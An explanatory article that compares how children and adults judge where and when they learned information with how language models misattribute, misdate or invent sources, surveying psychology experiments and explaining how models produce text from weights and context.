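# Source monitoring in children and language models: what the comparison explains about misattributed and misdated information

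## What is source monitoring, and where can a language model's information come from?

Source monitoring is how people judge where a memory, belief or statement came from, including who said it, where and when they came across it, and whether they saw it or only imagined it. Psychologists have run experiments on these judgements for decades, many with children, who make more mistakes than young adults. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make errors that look similar. They attribute real findings to the wrong authors, misdate events and cite articles that don't exist.

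Suppose someone asks a chatbot who introduced the idea of "reality monitoring", and it answers that Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye did, in a 1993 article in *Psychological Bulletin*. The names are right, but Johnson and Raye's article appeared in *Psychological Review* in 1981. Johnson wrote the 1993 *Psychological Bulletin* article with Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay. A person who had read both articles could easily make the same mistake. Whether the person's mistake and the chatbot's have the same explanation depends on how people and models arrive at a source.

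### Memories without labels

The 1993 article set out the source-monitoring framework, whose central claim is that a memory mostly carries no label giving its origin. Johnson and Mitchell's encyclopedia entry, *Source Monitoring*, explains that people instead infer the origin from the features that come to mind. *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) lists the main kinds of feature: where and when something happened, sensory detail such as colour or pitch, meaning and emotion, and traces of one's own thinking. Someone who remembers a news story with sound but no pictures may conclude that it came from the radio.

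None of these features identifies a memory's source with certainty, because memories from different sources overlap. Some dreams, for example, are more vivid than some waking events. People therefore compare what comes to mind with what they expect of each possible source, such as Chris having a deeper voice than Alex. Mitchell and MacPherson (2017), in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Source Memory*, add that the judgement depends on how much information of each kind is active, regardless of where it came from. The same process therefore produces both correct and mistaken attributions, and a mistaken one may feel the same as a correct one.

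People can also attribute a statement to a source from its content alone, without remembering when or where they encountered it. *Source memory for advertisements* describes a reader who credits a statement to a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics. Such guesses tend to be right as long as newspapers print what readers expect.

A woman wonders at noon whether she took her heart medicine that morning or only thought about taking it. She has a mental picture of the tablet in her palm and a faint memory of cold water. Memories with that kind of detail are usually of real events, so within a second she concludes that she took it. Johnson and Mitchell call this a heuristic judgement, and most everyday remembering involves nothing more. But she takes the same tablet every morning, so the picture may be from yesterday.

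A systematic judgement is slower and uses more information. She may recall that she overslept and ran for the bus, and conclude that she had no time to take the tablet, or she may count what is left in the packet. How far she goes depends on her criterion, which is the amount and kind of evidence she needs before she settles on a source. A vague mental picture is enough for a vitamin pill, but she will probably want to check the packet for heart medicine, because a second dose could harm her. According to Johnson and Mitchell, people make more errors when they apply lax criteria, give features the wrong weight, divide their attention or have too little time.

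### Knowing the fact and losing the source

Psychologists use "item memory" for remembering a fact or an object, and "source memory" for remembering how, when or from whom one got it. Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann (2024) explain in *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring* that people can recognise something as familiar from fairly little information but need more complete information to name its source. People can therefore remember an item without remembering its source. In a 1977 experiment, college students looked at photographs of faces in two different rooms. Two days later they picked out the right face 96 per cent of the time and the right room 58 per cent of the time, where guessing would have given 50 per cent.

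A strong memory for an item can make people too confident about its source. People who are very sure they have met something before also tend to be very sure of its source, even when they have the source wrong. *Boosting confidence without boosting performance*, by Sanders, Cowell and colleagues, discusses one explanation, that the strength of the item memory influences the judgement about its source.

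The loss goes further in "source amnesia". In 1911, the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède described a patient who could repeat details of a story he had read to her a few minutes earlier. She denied that anyone had read her a story and said the idea had merely passed through her mind. Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan (1984) studied this experimentally in *Retrieval without Recollection*. Two experimenters told eight patients with severe memory disorders invented facts about people, for instance that Bob Hope's father was a fireman. They asked about each fact again after one or four other questions, and then asked how the patient knew the answer. They also mixed in easy questions about figures such as Al Capone, so that "from the newspaper" or "at school" would be natural answers.

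On nearly 40 per cent of the trials in which patients recalled a fact, they did not recollect that either experimenter had told them. Healthy volunteers often mixed up the two experimenters but rarely forgot that one of them had told them the fact, even when they recalled the facts as poorly as the patients did. Schacter and colleagues call the volunteers' error "source forgetting" and reserve "source amnesia" for attributing a newly learned fact to a source outside the occasion on which one learned it. They also point out that many earlier experiments could not have detected source amnesia, because participants had to choose among the experimenter's own sources and could not answer "none of these".

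### One's own thoughts and the outside world

Source judgements differ in what a person has to tell apart. In external source monitoring, people distinguish between outside sources, as when they try to remember which of two colleagues told a joke. In internal source monitoring, they distinguish between things they did or thought themselves, such as a remark they made aloud and one they only thought of making. The woman with the tablet has an internal source monitoring problem, since both taking the tablet and thinking of taking it would have been her own doing. In reality monitoring, people distinguish what they generated themselves from what came from outside.

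According to Johnson and Raye's account of reality monitoring, the 1981 work in the opening example, memories of things people perceived tend to hold more sensory detail and more of the setting than memories of things they imagined, which tend to hold more traces of the mental work that produced them. On this account, people judge where a memory came from by weighing such features together or by comparing the memory with earlier ones whose origin they know.

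If that is right, more detailed imagining should produce more errors, and it does. In *Discriminating memories for actual and imagined taste experiences*, blindfolded volunteers tasted four common fruits and imagined the taste of four others, attending to either a few of the fruit's qualities or many. A week later, they were accurate about the fruits they had imagined in little detail, but tended to believe they had tasted the ones they had imagined in more detail. Similarly, in another experiment, people who imagined words in a speaker's voice were more likely to claim later that the speaker had said them. Both manipulations changed the features of the memory but not its true origin, so a stored label of that origin, if people had one to consult, should have prevented these errors.

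People also mistake their own words for someone else's more often than the reverse. Garrison and colleagues gave 45 adults familiar word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy", sometimes complete and sometimes with the second word missing, which the participants had to supply. At the test they saw or heard one word and had to say whether they had perceived its partner, imagined it, or never met the pair. Their recognition, corrected for false alarms, was better for pairs they had completed themselves (89.8 per cent) than for pairs they had been given complete (82.8 per cent), but they still mistook their own words for the experimenter's more often than the reverse. This was true whether they had seen or heard the pairs and whether they had spoken or only thought the words. One possible reason is that people expect to remember making something up, so they attribute a memory to somebody else when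 it comes without any trace of effort.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding program picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating these steps many times to produce a long answer.

The computation depends on the model's weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and then stay the same for every user and question. Each token enters as a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes through a stack of layers that transform it. The intermediate vectors, called activations, differ with every text.

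Information moves from one token to another through attention. In each layer the model multiplies a token's vector by three sets of weights to get a query, a key and a value. It then compares the current token's query q with the key k of each token up to and including the current one, and turns the results into shares that add up to one:

share of token j = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(q · kₘ / √d)

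Here d is the dimension of the key vectors, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the available tokens. The output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its share. A token whose key closely matches the query contributes a lot, and most others contribute almost nothing. A name in the first line of a document can therefore affect a word the model produces a thousand tokens later.

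Because tokens cannot attend to later ones, the keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows. The program stores them in a key-value cache and reuses them at every step. The model's context is the text it is currently processing, including any instructions, documents, the user's words and the model's own earlier replies. The model's weights do not change between replies, so information carries over within a conversation only through the context.

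Language models are trained in two main stages. In pretraining, the model receives large amounts of text from web pages, books and other material. For each token, the training program calculates a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, and adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. The training text contains little or nothing from after a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective set of material, such as example conversations and ratings of answers. It makes the model behave like an assistant and affects how readily it cites sources or admits ignorance.

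The pretraining loss does not require a model to keep a separate record of which document each piece of information came from. If an article prints its authors and year, the model is trained to predict those words like any others, and may learn them the same way. It may also learn the article's findings from many web pages that never mention the article.

### Three places an answer can come from

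A model's parametric knowledge is what it can produce from its weights alone. When someone asks the question about reality monitoring with no document attached, the names Johnson and Raye come from this knowledge. A correct source judgement would be that the answer comes from training and that no particular document is in view. If the model also gives a reference, that reference is a second piece of parametric knowledge with its own chance of being wrong, so a correct fact is poor evidence for the citation beside it. The reference identifies who published the idea but does not record where the model learned it, and the 1981 article itself may never have been in the training data.

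An answer can also come from text in the context, such as an encyclopedia entry that the user pasted in or a search tool returned. A correct judgement then names the document, and ideally also the passage and whether the user or the search tool supplied it. If the entry gives 1981 but the model would probably produce 1993 from its weights alone, an accurate report would identify whether the answer came from the entry or the weights. This is hard to check from outside when the two agree, because the model might have produced the same statement without the document. The fact that a document supports a statement therefore doesn't show that the statement came from it.

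The remaining possible source is the model's own earlier output. Once a model has written "1993", that date is part of the context, and later replies can draw on it just as they draw on a document. If the user asks two turns later where the date came from, the correct answer is that the model wrote it earlier in the conversation and got it from its weights at that point. It would be wrong to attribute the date to the user or to treat its presence in the conversation as independent confirmation. The keys and values for the model's words are stored in the same cache as those for the user's words, and the same attention operates on both. The model could tell them apart by the markers that open each speaker's turn, and by position and wording. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, test how well models do this with a word-pair task borrowed from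 research on people.

In practice, an answer can combine information from different origins. When a model summarises a document that leaves out a person's first name, it may add the name from its weights, and it may then use that summary in its next answer. The model also generates its source report, the statement of where an answer came from, token by token. The architecture has no separate channel for reporting the true origin, so a source report can be wrong in the same ways as any other sentence the model generates.

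### "Hallucination" and "confabulation"

A language model's false but plausible output is usually called "hallucination". Some writers dislike the word because a hallucination is a kind of perception. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) discusses Smith and colleagues' argument that anyone who applies the word to a language model must also believe that the model perceives. *Confabulation* (2024), a paper on the uses of such output, reports that "confabulation" has become more common partly for this reason. People also regard it as less stigmatising to those with mental illness and as making it clearer that no malice is involved. The paper acknowledges that both words come from psychiatry and liken the model to a human being.

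Confabulation has a fairly specific clinical meaning. In *Confabulation*, a chapter on patients with brain damage, Moscovitch calls it "honest lying" because the patient does not intend to deceive and does not know that the account is false. His patient HW, a 61-year-old man with frontal lobe damage, said that he had been married for about four months and that he had four children, the eldest of them 32. When asked how that was possible, HW laughed and said that they were adopted. His records showed that he had been married for more than thirty years.

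Many definitions say that confabulation fills a gap in memory. Moscovitch accepts this only for inventions like the adoption, which HW needed to reconcile two things he had already said. In his view, the four months filled no gap. He thinks the fault lies in retrieval. A cue brings up faulty material, and the processes that should search further and check the result fail to stop it. He had earlier described confabulation as source amnesia "magnified and extended to include a lifetime of experience", but in the chapter he treats the confusion about time and source as a symptom of this retrieval failure.

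Work on language models mostly defines confabulation by the gap in knowledge and leaves out the failed check. For *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), people provided examples of human confabulation by answering questions whose answers they did not know. One of them, asked about an American retirement account, invented a flat 15 per cent tax on withdrawals but used the right financial vocabulary. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) counts an error as confabulation only if no change made while running the model can correct it, as may be the case for events after the knowledge cutoff. If the model has the information and still answers wrongly, the paper calls the error a "semantic illusion", a term also used for people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, though they know that it was Noah. Classifying the wrong year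 in the opening example would therefore require further trials. If the model answered 1981 when the question was reworded, the error would be a semantic illusion.

In its full clinical sense, "confabulation" thus assumes a memory, a sincere speaker, and a check that should have caught the error. *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) takes the sincerity almost literally. Its prompts refer to a nonexistent section of examples, and the paper suggests that models "may honestly believe" the section is there. An answer that goes along with the prompt is weak evidence of such a belief, since a model could produce the same words without it. In a thinner sense, "confabulation" means only false content, including a false origin, with no intent to deceive and no sign that the gap was noticed. The invented 1993 reference fits that description, though even the lack of intent is an assumption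 about the model that we cannot verify from the sentence it produced.

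## How do children come to say how, and from whom, they know something?

Healthy adults rarely lose track of a source within seconds of learning something from it, but three-year-olds often do, or at least cannot name it. Developmental psychologists have mainly studied this either by letting a child find out what is in a box or tunnel and asking straight away how the child knows, or by teaching the child some facts and asking days later who taught them. Children improve most on the immediate question between three and five, and on the delayed one between about five and seven, so more than one ability is probably developing.

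### Knowing what is in the tunnel but not how

Gopnik and Graf (1988) ran one of the first of these experiments. Children learned about an object in only one way, such as seeing it or hearing about it from the experimenter, and then chose among possible answers when asked how they knew. O'Neill and Gopnik (1991) hid an object in a tunnel and let children see it, touch it, or hear from the experimenter what it was. As Matsui et al. (2006) describe the result, three-year-olds could identify the object but generally failed to explain how they knew. Four- and five-year-olds usually do considerably better in such experiments.

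A young child might fail such a question only because of its wording, so O'Neill and Chong (2001), in *Preschool Children's Difficulty Understanding the Types of Information*, let children answer without words. In their study, 20 three-year-olds and 20 four-year-olds discovered five things, each through a different sense. For example, they sniffed a bottle to find out that the bubble bath was strawberry, and dipped their fingers in a toy swimming pool to find out that the water was cold. The experimenter demonstrated each action but never named it. She then asked the children how they had found out, and asked them to show her.

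O'Neill and Chong asked children how they knew something and accepted either words or the right action as an answer. Three-year-olds succeeded on 47 per cent of trials and four-year-olds on 82 per cent. Six of the three-year-olds failed every trial. Some children just repeated what they had found out, such as "it's strawberry". The three-year-olds also did worse than the four-year-olds when they only had to pick the body part that a Mr Potato Head doll would need to find out the same thing, so their difficulty was not just in finding the words.

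But the age gap depends on the scoring. If only spoken answers count, the figures are 37 and 57 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant with so few children. Much of the four-year-olds' advantage came from answers they acted out, such as drinking from the cup again. They often knew which action had given them the information but did not put it into words.

### Learning facts from a puppet

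To test memory over longer delays, Drummey and Newcombe (2002) adapted the invented-facts task that Schacter and colleagues had used with patients. An experimenter or a puppet taught new facts to children aged four, six and eight. A week later, the children answered questions about the facts and said where they had learned them. Memory for the facts improved from four to eight, especially after six, while memory for the source improved mainly between four and six. Drummey and Newcombe scored the source only when the child got the fact right, so the older children's better source scores did not simply come from knowing more facts.

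Because the children could name any source they liked, they could make two kinds of mistake. A child might credit the puppet with something the experimenter taught, in which case she remembers the occasion but picks the wrong teacher, as Schacter's healthy volunteers often did. Or she might say that her mother told her, which places the learning outside the experiment and matches Schacter's definition of source amnesia. Four-year-olds made the second mistake more often than older children, who rarely made it. Drummey and Newcombe thought the pattern resembled the confabulations of patients with frontal lobe damage.

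That resemblance now looks doubtful. In *Longitudinal Investigation of Source Memory Reveals Different Developmental Trajectories*, Riggins (2014) followed three groups of children for three years, starting at ages four, six and eight. Each year, 30 to 43 children per group completed the task. They watched a video in which a woman and a clownfish puppet taught six obscure facts each, for instance that cheetahs are the only big cats that can't roar. A week later they answered 24 questions, some about these facts, some easy and some about things nobody had taught them. After each answer, the experimenter asked who had taught them that. Children who couldn't say who could choose between a parent, a teacher, the woman, the puppet, and "just knew" or guessed.

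Drummey and Newcombe had not offered that last option, and it made a large difference. When children had it, outside errors stayed about the same between ages four and ten, while "just knew" and guessing became less common with age. Riggins concludes that young children notice when they cannot identify a source and admit it if the experimenter lets them, instead of wrongly naming a teacher or parent.

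This reading may give the children too much credit. A four-year-old who says she "just knew" a fact from last week's video has still failed to connect it with the video, and she may sincerely believe she has always known it, a mistake about time that young children often make. Riggins counted "guessed" and "just knew" together, so the results cannot distinguish an honest admission from a false belief.

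Errors within the experiment, in which children confused the two teachers, rose between ages four and five and again between six and seven. The rise probably reflects progress, because as fewer children answer "just knew", more of them place the learning in the right setting, and some of those then choose the wrong teacher. Children can evidently remember part of a source, since Riggins had to leave out 24 test sessions with too few usable answers, mostly from children who said that the facts came from the video but would not say whether they came from the woman or the puppet.

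Memory for the facts rose steadily over the whole age range. Correct pairings of fact and teacher did not increase between ages four and five, rose between five and seven, and changed little after that. Riggins also counted how often children named the right teacher, whether or not they knew the fact, and this rose steadily too. The spurt between five and seven was therefore specific to pairing a fact with its teacher.

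Practice makes this finding slightly less certain. From the second year of the study, returning children could expect to be asked about sources, and at six and eight they named more sources correctly than newcomers of the same age. Riggins argues that practice would help every group equally and so could not produce a spurt in one of them. This assumes five-year-olds gain as much from practice as seven-year-olds.

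The woman and the clownfish were also very easy to tell apart. Lindsay, Johnson and Kwon (1991) showed in *Developmental changes in memory source monitoring* that similar sources are easier to confuse. This fits the source-monitoring framework, since similar speakers leave similar features in memory. Riggins would probably have found more errors inside the experiment if the sources had been two teachers of the same age and sex.

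### Weak links between facts and settings

There are three main explanations for why young children do badly on these tasks. They may remember the fact and the setting but link the two only weakly (psychologists call forming such links "binding"). They may have too little executive control, the abilities people use to hold information in mind, suppress wrong answers and direct a search through memory. Or they may not yet understand that knowledge has causes, and so not connect having looked into the box with knowing what is in it.

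The spurt between the ages of five and seven is the best evidence for binding. Riggins cites similar evidence from Sluzenski, Newcombe and Kovacs (2006), who showed children animals, backgrounds, and animals on backgrounds. Between four and six, children got better at remembering which animal went with which background, but not at remembering the animals or backgrounds alone.

Binding depends on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that is still developing at this age. Riggins and Spencer (2020), in *Habitual sleep is associated with both source memory and hippocampal subfield volume*, used the fact-learning task with 200 children aged four to eight. The younger half remembered both the fact and its source only about 15 per cent of the time. Earlier work on the same children had related their scores to the size of one part of the hippocampus. Better source memory went with a larger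 volume in the younger children but a smaller volume in the older ones. Riggins and Spencer suggest that the older children's brains may be pruning surplus connections. This may be right, but the correlation is weak evidence for it, because the explanation could fit a correlation in either direction.

Weak binding also does not easily explain the errors that five-year-olds make right after a lesson. In *That was last time!*, 79 four- and five-year-olds took part in a staged lesson and answered questions about how they had learned the facts, either immediately or two to three days later. The five-year-olds were more accurate after the delay, while the four-year-olds did equally well at both times. A stored link should be strongest immediately after the lesson, so the five-year-olds' early errors must have some other cause, perhaps how they understood the question.

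The kind of lesson seems to matter as well. In *I Remember When You Taught Me That!*, 60 children aged four and five took part in two lively, interactive lessons. Several days later, most could correctly say how they had learned at least some of the facts. This is a low standard, but a child who could not bind facts to their sources would not meet it.

### Executive control

If weak executive control is what limits children's ability to name sources, children with stronger control should name them more accurately. Earhart and Roberts (2014), in *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring*, tested this with 263 children aged four to eight, who learned about the human body from a live demonstration and from a story. Four to seven days later, the children sorted photographs into those they remembered and those they did not, and then sorted the remembered ones by source, which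 separated memory for the items from memory for their sources. The children also repeated strings of digits forwards and backwards, which tests working memory, and played games that required them to suppress an obvious response, for example by saying "day" when shown a picture of the moon.

Earhart and Roberts found that children with better working memory named more sources correctly, with correlations of 0.23 and 0.27 for the two digit tests. When they controlled for age, both correlations fell to 0.10 and were no longer significant. Riggins similarly found that neither working memory nor IQ predicted which children would improve most at naming sources between ages five and seven.

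These findings count against the idea that executive control explains why one five-year-old does better than another. They are less informative about why eight-year-olds do better than four-year-olds, because executive control grows with age, and removing the effect of age also removes much of whatever executive control contributes to development. Many children also scored close to the maximum on the games that tested suppression, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

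Another part of the experiment fits the executive explanation better. Half the children sorted photographs into one box at a time, for example looking first for everything from the story and then for everything from the demonstration. The other half had both boxes in front of them and chose one for each photograph. Children were 76 per cent accurate with both boxes present and 66 per cent accurate with one at a time. The four- to six-year-olds accounted for the difference, while the seven- and eight-year-olds did about equally well either way.

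The older children may have compared the two sources without help, while the younger ones did so only when the boxes prompted them. The scoring could also explain part of the difference, because a photograph left out of both boxes counted as an error, and it was easier to leave one out when the boxes came separately. Still, many younger children must have had usable information about the source that they didn't use when considering one source at a time.

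### Understanding that knowledge has causes

The remaining explanation is that children fail because they do not understand that looking, feeling or listening produces knowledge. Perner and Ruffman (1995) argued that children without this understanding never form proper memories of the experiences that informed them. O'Neill and Gopnik assumed instead that three-year-olds remember the experiences, which are only moments old, but do not connect them to what they now believe.

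Haigh and Robinson (2007), in *What Children Know About the Source of their Knowledge*, tested these two versions against each other. They used pairs of toys that differed in either colour or hardness, but not both. A pair might be two frogs that look alike, one hard and one soft. A puppet slips one of them into a tunnel. The child looks at it through a window but has to guess which one it is, because the frogs look the same. The experimenter then reaches in, feels the frog and says it is the soft one. The child now knows which frog it is, but only because the experimenter said so.

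In the first experiment, 37 children between three and a half and five and a half reported who had looked and who had felt more accurately than they reported how they knew. In the second, 30 slightly younger children had to say who had given the right answer and what the well-informed player had said. They averaged 3.07 out of 4 on these questions and 1.63 out of 4 on "How do you know?". Many children remembered everything an adult would need to work out the source, but still did not name it. This supports O'Neill and Gopnik's version over Perner and Ruffman's.

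It also fits poorly with fuzzy-trace theory, according to which people store the exact details of an experience separately from its gist and forget the details sooner. Haigh and Robinson point out that on this theory the source is one of those details, so a child who can retrieve it should be able to report it. In the source-monitoring framework, by contrast, naming the source takes a further inference, which a child may not make.

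Haigh and Robinson think the children did not simply misunderstand the question, because they answered it better when they had seen or felt the toy themselves than when the experimenter had told them about it. But a child who always says "I saw it" or "I felt it" would produce the same pattern, and children in these games do tend to give their own experience as the source when it was not.

### Using a source before being able to name it

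Children may take account of a source even when they fail to report it. Robinson and Whitcombe (2003), in *Children's Suggestibility in Relation to Their Understanding about Sources of Knowledge*, examined this with 54 children from a nursery class, with an average age of four years and three months, and a reception class a year older. The child and the experimenter each looked at or felt a hidden toy, and the experimenter then contradicted whatever the child had said. The child had to decide which toy it was and say whether they knew from looking, from feeling, or from what the experimenter said. The same children also watched videos in which one adult looked into a box, another felt inside, and the two disagreed about the contents. The children had to decide which adult was right and say how that adult knew.

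| Average score out of 4 | Nursery class | Reception class |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel: chose the right toy | 3.33 | 3.83 |
| Tunnel: named the source of their own belief | 2.33 | 3.00 |
| Video: chose the right toy | 2.23 | 2.83 |
| Video: said how the adult they believed had found out | 3.26 | 3.37 |

In the tunnel game, the younger children were good at knowing when to change their minds, but they named their source correctly about as often as if they had guessed. To check whether the children simply accepted the experimenter's suggestion whenever they felt unsure, Robinson and Whitcombe included trials on which neither player had any useful information. Children accepted her suggestion an average of 1.65 times out of 2 when she was well informed, but only 0.91 times out of 2 when she was guessing too, so they were considering what she could have found out as well as their own uncertainty.

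The video results showed the opposite pattern. The children could usually remember whether an adult had looked or felt, but the younger ones could not reliably work out which adult to believe. The skill they showed in the tunnel game may therefore depend on taking part. Children who played the tunnel game first did better on the videos, perhaps because they could draw on their own experience of looking and feeling.

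A more demanding test is whether children reconsider a belief when its source turns out to be unreliable. In Robinson, Haigh and Nurmsoo's *Children's Working Understanding of Knowledge Sources* (2008), after the child had named the toy, the experimenter said he wasn't sure he had felt or looked properly and asked whether it could be the other toy. His doubt should worry only a child who had relied on him. Of 38 children aged three to five, 37 stayed confident when they had felt the toy themselves, but only 16 when they had relied on the experimenter. Most of those who changed their minds were four-year-olds. Of the twelve three-year-olds who were confident about a toy they had felt, eight were just as confident about one they had only heard about.

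Nineteen of the 38 children could not correctly say whether the experimenter had been their source. Six of these still lost confidence only when they should have, and none showed the opposite pattern. This is evidence that children can use a source without being able to name it, but six is a small number, and 28 of the 38 either passed both tests or failed both. Haigh and Robinson found clearer evidence in a similar experiment with 59 children, where those who could not say that the experimenter had told them responded to his doubts in the same way as those who could. But when Robinson and colleagues had the experimenter wait two minutes before voicing his doubts, three- to four-year-olds no longer reconsidered, whereas four- to five-year-olds still did.

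Children who adjust their beliefs in this way must in some sense register that knowledge depends on what a person saw or felt. Many of them cannot yet make the explicit step from "he felt it and told me" to "that is how I know". This limitation explains failures seconds after the event well, but it explains the rapid improvement between ages five and seven poorly, because most children can make that step by then. Weak binding better explains errors after a week. Executive control may contribute at both ages, since naming a source requires a search and often a comparison, but direct tests have so far given it the least support.

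### When somebody disagrees

A child may also need a reason to look for the source. In ordinary conversation, people mostly ask "How do you know?" when they doubt what someone has said. Mahr, Mascaro and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of disagreement on children's source memory performance*, tested whether such doubt helps children remember their source. One hundred Hungarian children aged three and four either looked into a box or heard from an experimenter what was in it. A puppet cat then asked what was inside. The puppet either agreed with the child's answer or said the box must hold something else, and then asked how the child knew. Finally, the puppet asked the child to choose between having seen it and having heard it from someone.

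Four-year-olds named the right source more often after disagreement than after agreement (69 against 59 per cent in the first experiment, and 66 against 56 per cent in a preregistered replication). The difference fell just short of statistical significance in the first experiment but was clearly significant when the two were combined. Disagreement did not help three-year-olds (27 per cent after disagreement, 32 after agreement), who did little better than guessing even when given a choice of two answers.

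The children could not know in advance whether Zirmi would disagree, so the disagreement must have affected how they searched for the source or reported it, rather than how they stored it. Disagreement made their answers more accurate, but they mentioned a source about equally often in both conditions. When they could choose between the two sources, four-year-olds were right about 79 per cent of the time, and disagreement made no difference. They must therefore sometimes have failed the open question because they did not retrieve information they had. The experiments had no neutral condition, though, so agreement may have made children careless instead of disagreement making them careful.

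In the replication, children were better at reporting that someone had told them (72 per cent) than that they had seen something themselves (50 per cent), the reverse of what Haigh and Robinson found. Mahr and colleagues counted pointing at the experimenter as correct when she had been the source, which made that answer easier to give. But the difference also appeared when children chose between two spoken options, so scoring cannot fully explain it. In Haigh and Robinson's game, a child who learned from the experimenter had also just looked or felt, and so had a tempting wrong answer, whereas Zirmi's children had only one source on each trial.

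Baer et al. (2025) compared the effects of agreement and disagreement on English- and Turkish-speaking children. Turkish verb endings can mark whether a speaker witnessed an event or learned of it indirectly. After disagreement, Turkish-speaking three- and four-year-olds were better at recognising that they had seen something than that someone had told them, but there was no reliable difference after agreement. Children do not seem to learn to report seeing and hearsay in a fixed order. Which is easier to report depends on what else the child did with the object and on how the listener responds.

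## How do children come to know when they learned something?

Young children who cannot say who taught them a fact often misjudge when they learned it too, and many say they have always known it. In *Children's Understanding of Knowledge Acquisition*, Taylor, Esbensen and Bennett (1994) taught four- and five-year-olds new facts, such as that a tiger's stripes camouflage it, and immediately asked whether the children had known these facts for a long time or had learned them that day. Most said they had known them for a long time, and they answered similarly about facts they had just learned from chemistry demonstrations.

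Colour words were easier for five-year-olds, who tended to say that they had not known the new words before the session but had always known the familiar ones. Four-year-olds did not distinguish between the two, though they did better when the experimenter made the teaching more obvious. Children may overlook their own learning partly because they do not notice that anyone is teaching them.

Esbensen, Taylor and Stoess (1997) tested whether children notice learning more easily when they learn to do something than when they learn a fact. *Young Children's Reports of When Events Occurred* (Tang, Dickey and Samuelsen, 2016) describes the study, in which four- and five-year-olds were taught made-up facts, such as that an animal called a grambee eats grass, and made-up movements, such as "zwibbing", which means bending over and twisting to reach for the floor behind one's heels. Children recognised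 the movements as new more often than the facts, but most still did not realise that they had just learned something. In one of the two experiments, they answered at random even about small gifts they had just received, so they had probably not understood the questions.

Children also expected other children to know the new animal facts, which suggests that the children in these experiments were not just trying to seem clever, since knowledge that others share is nothing special. A result from one of the 1994 experiments is weaker evidence on this point. The children also received stickers, and 90 per cent correctly said that they had got them that day. They evidently understood the question, but owning a sticker for a long time is nothing to boast about, so they could still have been showing off about the facts.

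Three-year-olds make a similar mistake about what they used to believe. Sobel, Li and Corriveau (2007) describe experiments in which children opened a crayon box and found candles. Three-year-olds typically said they had known all along that it held candles, whereas five-year-olds said they had first expected crayons.

In *Older (but not younger) preschoolers understand that knowledge differs between people*, Caza, Atance and Bernstein (2016) asked 48 children whether they had known as babies that clocks tell time, or that people clean their teeth with a toothbrush. Only the five-year-olds, as a group, answered "no" more often than chance. The three-year-olds mostly said "yes", and they were just as likely to say that an unfamiliar six-month-old knew these things. They may have tended to say "yes" to any question, although Caza and colleagues excluded three children who did badly on control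 questions such as whether fish have feet.

Nobody remembers being unable to read a clock at six months, so a child has to work out the correct answer by reasoning about what babies can know. A better memory would therefore not have helped the three-year-olds much. But this reasoning is not enough for children to recognise that they have just learned something. Many five-year-olds in the 1994 study still said they had long known what they had just heard.

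### Facts that everybody seems to know

The content of a fact also affects whether children recognise it as new. The psychologists Shelbie Sutherland and Andrei Cimpian (2015) told four- to seven-year-olds new facts about either a whole category or one individual. The University of Illinois's *Learning categorical information gives children a feeling of déjà vu* gives the example of opossums, which "make their homes in foliage". Children who heard this about opossums in general often felt they had already known it. Children were better at recognising it as new when they heard it about one particular opossum. Older children were more accurate overall, but the difference between the two kinds of fact did not shrink with age.

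The two sentences about opossums are almost identical, and children heard both for the first time in the experiment. A general failure to remember recent learning should therefore affect both about equally. Sutherland and Cimpian suggest that children assume that facts about categories are important and widely shared, and so feel they must have known them all along.

Other evidence fits this suggestion. In *Children expect generic knowledge to be widely shared*, 192 children of the same ages heard facts such as "Hedgehogs eat hexapods" or "This hedgehog eats hexapods". They were more likely to say that their mothers and other people knew the fact when it was about hedgehogs in general than when it was about one hedgehog. A child who thinks that everyone knows something may include herself. She would then be using the fact's content to judge when she learned it, much as a reader may credit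 a statement to a left-wing newspaper because of its politics. This may also explain why children recognised zwibbing as new more often than the diet of grambees, since they had no reason to think that everyone could zwib.

Sutherland worries that children who do not notice they have learned something, such as a stereotype, will be unable to correct it if it turns out to be wrong. That may be too pessimistic. *Knowing-it-all but still learning* found that young children were more overconfident than older children and adults, but also more willing to revise their answers. They believed they knew what "chartreuse" meant, yet changed their choice of colour after seeing another child choose differently. But the other child's choice gave them a reason to reconsider, which a child who has absorbed a stereotype may not get.

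### How long ago, and when

Adults, too, have to work out when things happened. Friedman (1993), in *Memory for the time of past events*, reviewed the research on adults and concluded that human memory has no single, natural code for time. People may therefore have to work out when an event happened each time they remember it. They can use two different kinds of information. Temporal distance is how long ago the event happened, relative to the present or to another event. Temporal location is its place in a pattern such as the day, the week or the year.

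A person may judge how long ago an event happened (its distance) from an impression of how old the memory is, without knowing any dates. Working out when it happened (its location in time) usually takes some reasoning. In *Development of Temporal-Reconstructive Abilities*, Friedman and Lyon (2005) describe how adults tried to remember the time of an earthquake some nine months earlier. Many worked out the time of day from what they had been doing, such as having lunch. This requires a memory that contains a useful clue, general knowledge about time, and enough control over one's thinking to combine the two.

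Preschoolers have little of the general knowledge about time that helps people date events. Friedman asked children about an event from seven weeks earlier. Four-year-olds could say what time of day it had happened, but not the day of the week, month or season. Six- and eight-year-olds could also place it on these longer scales.

Friedman and Lyon tested how well children use clues to work out when something happened. They staged two classroom demonstrations within about a week of Halloween. In one, an assistant handed out autumn leaves and put a Halloween mask and a jacket into a "mystery box". In the other, hot air pushed a boiled egg out of a bottle. Three months later, 86 children aged four to thirteen answered questions about both. Of the 26 nursery children, 21 could report something correct about the egg, but only 7 could do so for the box. Eleven children mentioned the leaves when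 explaining how they knew the month or season, all of them in third grade or above. By six, most children could interpret clues to the time of imaginary events. Younger schoolchildren therefore seem to have been limited more by how few useful details they remembered than by their reasoning.

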